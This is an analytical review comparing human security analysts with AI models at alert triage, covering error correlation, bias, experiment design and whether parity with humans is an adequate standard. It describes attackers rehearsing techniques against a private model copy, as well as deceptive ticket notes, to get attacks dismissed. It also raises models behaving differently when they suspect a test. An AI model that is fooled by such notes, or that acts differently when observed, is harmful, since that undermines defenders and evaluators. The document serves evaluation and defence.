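Weak human baselines are common. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used in tests of AI models and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims about whether humans or models perform better. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, describe researchers who claimed that an image classifier outperformed humans after testing one person.

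The table combines recommendations from Cowley and colleagues and from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) and applies them to alert triage. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities.

| What researchers should match or report | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Who the people are and how they were recruited | Students stand in for working analysts |
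| How many people took part and how much they differed | The result depends on which person the researchers happened to pick |
| The same cases, in random order | Easier cases look like greater skill |
| The same evidence and tools | One side reads a complete file while the other has to search for it |
| Time limits, pay and instructions | People guess because they are rushed or have no reason to try |
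| Uncertainty, and the number of runs for a model | A chance difference looks like a real one |

McCaslin and colleagues also ask researchers to explain any remaining differences between the human and AI tests. For triage, researchers should also say how they counted inconclusive answers.

Test conditions for people and models should not always be identical. A model can triage an alert in seconds and never gets tired, while a person may need fifteen minutes and a break. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* distinguishes performance from competence, because a low score may reflect how the task was presented to someone rather than what they can do. Researchers who want to know whether a misleading hint affects people more than models should match the conditions closely and prevent fatigue. A company choosing between a model and a night shift of analysts needs to know how each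 performs under real working conditions, including the analysts' fatigue.

### A faulty comparison

The miss rates reported by Layman and Roden and by Tsegai and colleagues don't by themselves show that even students are better than the model. Layman and Roden's mostly student volunteers missed an average of 31% of real alarms in the group with more false alarms. The model's miss rate, from the best standard method in Tsegai and colleagues, was 40.4%. Real attacks made up a similar share of the alerts, at 14% and 18%.

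The volunteers and the model did different tasks. The volunteers judged suspicious logins from a card with six facts, using a guide that rated how worrying each city was and listed typical travel times. They had also practised on five alarms whose answers they could check. Nearly all the attacks GPT-4.1 faced were probes of a web server. It was given only the alert, had to search for any other information, and had no practice.

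The 40.4% miss rate also comes from only one way of using GPT-4.1. The same model missed 3.1% of the same attacks under a redesigned procedure, and using that figure instead would suggest that students miss ten times as many attacks as the model. The human average is just as unreliable, since the median volunteer in that group missed only 14% of the real alarms and the worst missed 71%.

The comparison also ignores false alarms. The volunteers escalated about 23% of the harmless alerts, and the model escalated 1 of 1,022. Someone who escalates more readily will miss fewer attacks without being any better at recognising them. Psychologists separate skill from caution with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

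d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The volunteers score about 0.50 + 0.74 = 1.2, and the model about 0.24 + 3.1 = 3.3. By this measure the model was far better at telling attacks from harmless activity.

That conclusion is no sounder than the first, because the model's alerts may have been easier to tell apart, and no calculation can remove that difference in the material.

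A fairer comparison would take little effort. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes the volunteers' test software and all 73 alarms, and both are public. Researchers could give a model the same cards, guide and practice alarms. They should also write some new cards, since a model may have seen the old ones in training. The comparison would measure how well the volunteers and the model interpret evidence, but not how well they search for it.

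### Errors that many copies share

Two investigators with the same error rate can pose different risks. No two of the fingerprint examiners that Ulery and colleagues tested made the same false match. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports that a limited number of the 173 examiners tested made most of the errors. A laboratory can retrain those people, and their mistakes affect only their own cases, whereas a weakness in a model is present wherever that model is used.

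Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how far copies of a model share errors. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, chose between a true and a false answer to each question and bet on their choices. The correlation ρ between two copies' errors was about 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The number of independent forecasters to which N copies are equivalent is:

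N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

By this formula, ten copies count as 10 / 7.3 ≈ 1.4 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, since the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. The ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of them would count as roughly 2.2 independent models.

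These were small models answering questions about popular misconceptions, which probably encourage shared mistakes. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of more than 350 models, also found substantial overlap. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies.

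*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are harder to interpret because the paper defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. By this definition, two people who answered "about 50%" to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both errors would depend on what happened.

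*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) raises the more general objection that two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither influences the other and they have nothing special in common. In ALERT-BENCH, for example, all five standard methods missed the same 26 attacks, whereas independent errors would have produced only about nine shared misses. However, 20 of the 26 came from one type of scan, which may have been harder to recognise.

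People share errors on hard cases too. The fingerprint examiners often wrongly excluded the same pairs of prints, though their false matches were not on the same pairs. To find out whether models share more errors than people, researchers would have to measure the correlation between errors within each group on the same cases.

An invented example shows why the correlation matters. Suppose 100 companies each miss 10% of attack techniques, and somebody tries one technique against all of them. It gets past ten companies on average, whether or not their errors are related. The standard deviation of that number is:

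√[N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)],

where N is 100 and p is 10%. If the companies' errors are independent, the standard deviation is 3, so a technique will usually get past between 4 and 16 companies. If they all use one model and ρ is 0.70, it is about 25. Most techniques then fail almost everywhere, while a few succeed almost everywhere.

### Rehearsal, blinding and suspicion of a test

Attackers can look for those few techniques in advance. In simulations, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found that an attacker who could see a model's verdict and try again got more attacks dismissed. Rehearsing against human analysts is riskier, because any of them may notice the attempt and start looking for the attacker. A fixed set of test cases will therefore tend to overstate performance against a determined opponent more for a model than for an analyst.

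A model can also start again without what it has just learned, an advantage people lack. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answers with those it gave when the person's race and gender were left out.

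Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender reduced its average preference for some groups, but moved its individual answers further from those it gave without that information. The average gap grew from 3.85 to 4.64 in log-odds. Telling it to imagine that it didn't know race and gender increased the gap to 9.24. Telling a model to disregard a hint is therefore a poor substitute for removing the hint.

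Christian and Mazor then let each model put questions to a fresh copy of itself, so that information left out of a question could not influence the answer. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted the copy only 24% of the time, and about a third of its questions still revealed the person's gender through pronouns. A case manager or a separate program should therefore remove such facts, as in blinded forensic work.

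An experimenter can show a model the same case with and without a hint on the same afternoon, because a fresh copy remembers nothing. Ulery and colleagues waited about seven months before showing examiners the same prints again. In human studies, it is usually more practical to give the two versions to different people. The model loses its advantage if the agent keeps any memory between cases.

People and models may both behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* cites evidence that forensic analysts do so in proficiency tests, which they usually know they are taking. The Houston Forensic Science Center deals with this by mixing invented cases into its ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it did this in six laboratory sections, including fingerprints,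 firearms and digital evidence. The staff first studied how real cases arrived so that the invented ones would look the same.

A model might recognise a test from an invented company name or unusually tidy logs. Researchers could check this by mixing test cases with real past cases and asking a separate group of analysts, and separate copies of the model, to pick out the tests. If neither group does better than chance, suspicion of being tested is unlikely to explain the results. Researchers should not give this task to the analysts and copies whose failure rates they are comparing, because it would make them suspicious.

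### An experiment that would answer the question

In a useful experiment, people and models would investigate the same alerts with the same search software, which would record every search. Each alert would have several versions that differ only in a note on the ticket.

| Version | Note on the ticket | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | An unrelated note of the same length | Ordinary errors |
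| Repeated | The neutral note again | Inconsistency |
| Hint | A colleague thinks the alert is nothing | Contextual bias |
| True explanation | The company scanned its own servers, and it did | Use of relevant evidence |
| False explanation | The same note, but there was no scan | Resistance to deception |

The logs must contain enough evidence to expose the false explanation. Otherwise the experiment would count it as a failure when people and models believed a reasonable report. The experiment also needs cases where the colleague's explanation is true, because an investigator who rejected every note would never be deceived but would raise many false alarms. Another version, in which the colleague's note suggests the alert is serious, would test whether hints also create false alarms.

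The comparison should have four groups: analysts alone, models alone, analysts who read a model's report first, and analysts who record a verdict before reading it. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study of real firearms cases that gives a reason to separate the last two. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion, which would mean, for example, a rise from 2% to about 9% of cases. More disagreement does not prove that the second examiner caught more errors, but an experiment with known answers could show whether that happens.

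Let M be the share of attacks that a group closes. The main results are:

effect of the hint = M(hint) − M(neutral)

D = effect of the hint on models − effect of the hint on people.

If D is positive, the hint harms the models more than people. Random inconsistency does not distort D, because it affects the neutral and hinted versions alike. The repeated version is still needed for each model and setting, to calculate the excess change rate and to see how reliable a single verdict is. Canale found no changes in 169 repeated verdicts, but notes that Gemini 4 can be inconsistent.

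The same formulas work for the false explanation. They also work for harmless alerts if false alarms are counted instead of missed attacks. To study confirmation bias in the search, researchers would also count how many searches could have contradicted the note. They should decide what counts as such a search before seeing any verdicts.

#### How many people and cases

Suppose analysts miss 20% of attacks with a neutral note and 30% with a hint, while the model misses the same share with both. D is then −10 points. A common aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, which requires:

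D² = 7.85 × (V_people + V_model).

The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², and the two V terms are the uncertainties of the two hint effects, expressed as variances. For people:

V_people = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, n is the number of attack verdicts in each version, m is how many of those come from each analyst, and ρ is how similar one analyst's errors are to one another. With ten attacks per analyst in each version and a guess of 0.05 for ρ, this is 0.37 × 1.45 / n.

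The model judges every attack in both versions, so only the changed verdicts matter:

V_model = [b + c − (b − c)²] / K,

where b is the share of attacks it catches with the neutral note but misses with the hint, c is the share that change the other way, and K is the number of different attacks. If 5% change in each direction by chance and K is 200, V_model is 0.0005. The experiment then needs about 690 human verdicts on attacks in each version, or roughly 70 analysts.

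That is a large experiment for this field, but the Cloud Security Alliance recruited 148 people for its trial. Detecting a difference of five points instead of ten would take about 280 analysts and 800 attacks. Running the model more times on each attack can't replace adding attacks, because repeated runs tend to fail on the same ones. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes a hint works about equally well on every case. Each additional version or group would need more people.

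#### Rare attacks

If one alert in five is an attack, each analyst has to judge 100 alerts to see 20 attacks. At five minutes per alert, this takes a little over eight hours. If one alert in 100 is an attack, as in some real queues, the analyst has to judge 2,000 alerts, which takes about 167 hours and is too long for volunteers.

The solution is to run the main experiment with more attacks than usual, then plant a small number in a working SOC's queue. The SOC's normal alerts already provide a realistic base rate, and the analysts don't know which alerts are tests. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a similar method that injects synthetic attacks to measure a SOC's performance. The managers would have to know about the test so that nobody shut down a real server because of an invented attack. A model could triage a copy of the same queue. Comparing the results with those of the main experiment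 would show whether the analysts or the model miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare.

#### Counting and scoring

Researchers should count missed attacks as well as missed alerts, because one attack may set off several alerts. In Canale's simulations, one Gemini model closed 31 of the 59 alerts that came from attacks (53%), but left 17 of the 39 attacks with no open alert (44%). In another set-up, Gemini 4 closed 109 attack alerts but missed no attacks.

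Tsegai and colleagues' methods for handling uncertainty are worth copying. All their systems judged the same alerts, so they could base significance tests on the alerts where two systems disagreed. The redesigned procedure caught 86 attacks that the best standard method missed, and missed only two that the standard method caught. The researchers also checked whether any attack's log entry was indistinguishable from one for harmless activity. Three of the 225 attacks had entries that matched harmless ones except in details such as the time, and the redesigned procedure missed all three.

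Another language model should not decide which verdicts are correct. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge would have made the same mistake. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that researchers state what result would disprove their conclusion and whether they committed to that criterion beforehand. In this comparison, researchers could state the largest value of D at which they would still conclude that the model is no worse than humans.

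### Parity or a stricter standard

Suppose the experiment shows that a model misses exactly as many attacks as trained analysts. One view is that this is good enough to let the model close alerts. Refusing a model because it makes mistakes protects nobody if the people it would replace make just as many. The alternative may also be worse than an analyst's verdict, since many alerts get no human attention. If analysts miss 10% of the attacks they examine but examine only half of all alerts, they miss 55% of attacks overall. A model that misses 20% but examines everything would be a large improvement. (Analysts usually try to examine the most suspicious alerts first, so the real advantage would be smaller.)

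Shared errors change how harm is distributed, but in the example of 100 companies the average number of successful attacks was ten with or without them. The argument for requiring a model to do better than people is about this distribution. A model's errors are copied at scale, so one error can expose many companies on the same day, when there may not be enough specialists to help all of them. Analysts' errors are not fully independent either, since many analysts learn from the same courses and follow the same procedures.

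Rehearsal is a stronger reason for a stricter standard, because it raises the average too. Suppose an attacker can try k different techniques on a private copy of the model before using one that works. If the model misses each technique with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that misses only 2% of techniques would let such an attacker through 33% of the time if k is 20. An unrehearsed attack would succeed 10% of the time against analysts who miss 10% of techniques. To hold the attacker to that same rate, the model could miss only about 0.5%. These figures overstate the problem if the attacker can't copy the company's instructions, tools and records, or if a model that resists one technique tends to resist similar ones.

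Parity with human analysts is therefore a reasonable standard for automated scans and common malware, whose operators seldom adapt to one company's defences, but it is too weak for attackers who can practise against the model. For those attackers, the test should include attacks that a skilled team has already practised on the model, and the resulting miss rate should be compared with the analysts'.

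A company can also reduce the harm from a model's errors by limiting which alerts the model may close. In Canale's recommended design, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts to analysts. Over three simulated periods, the detection software found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, but it missed four attacks in three later simulations.
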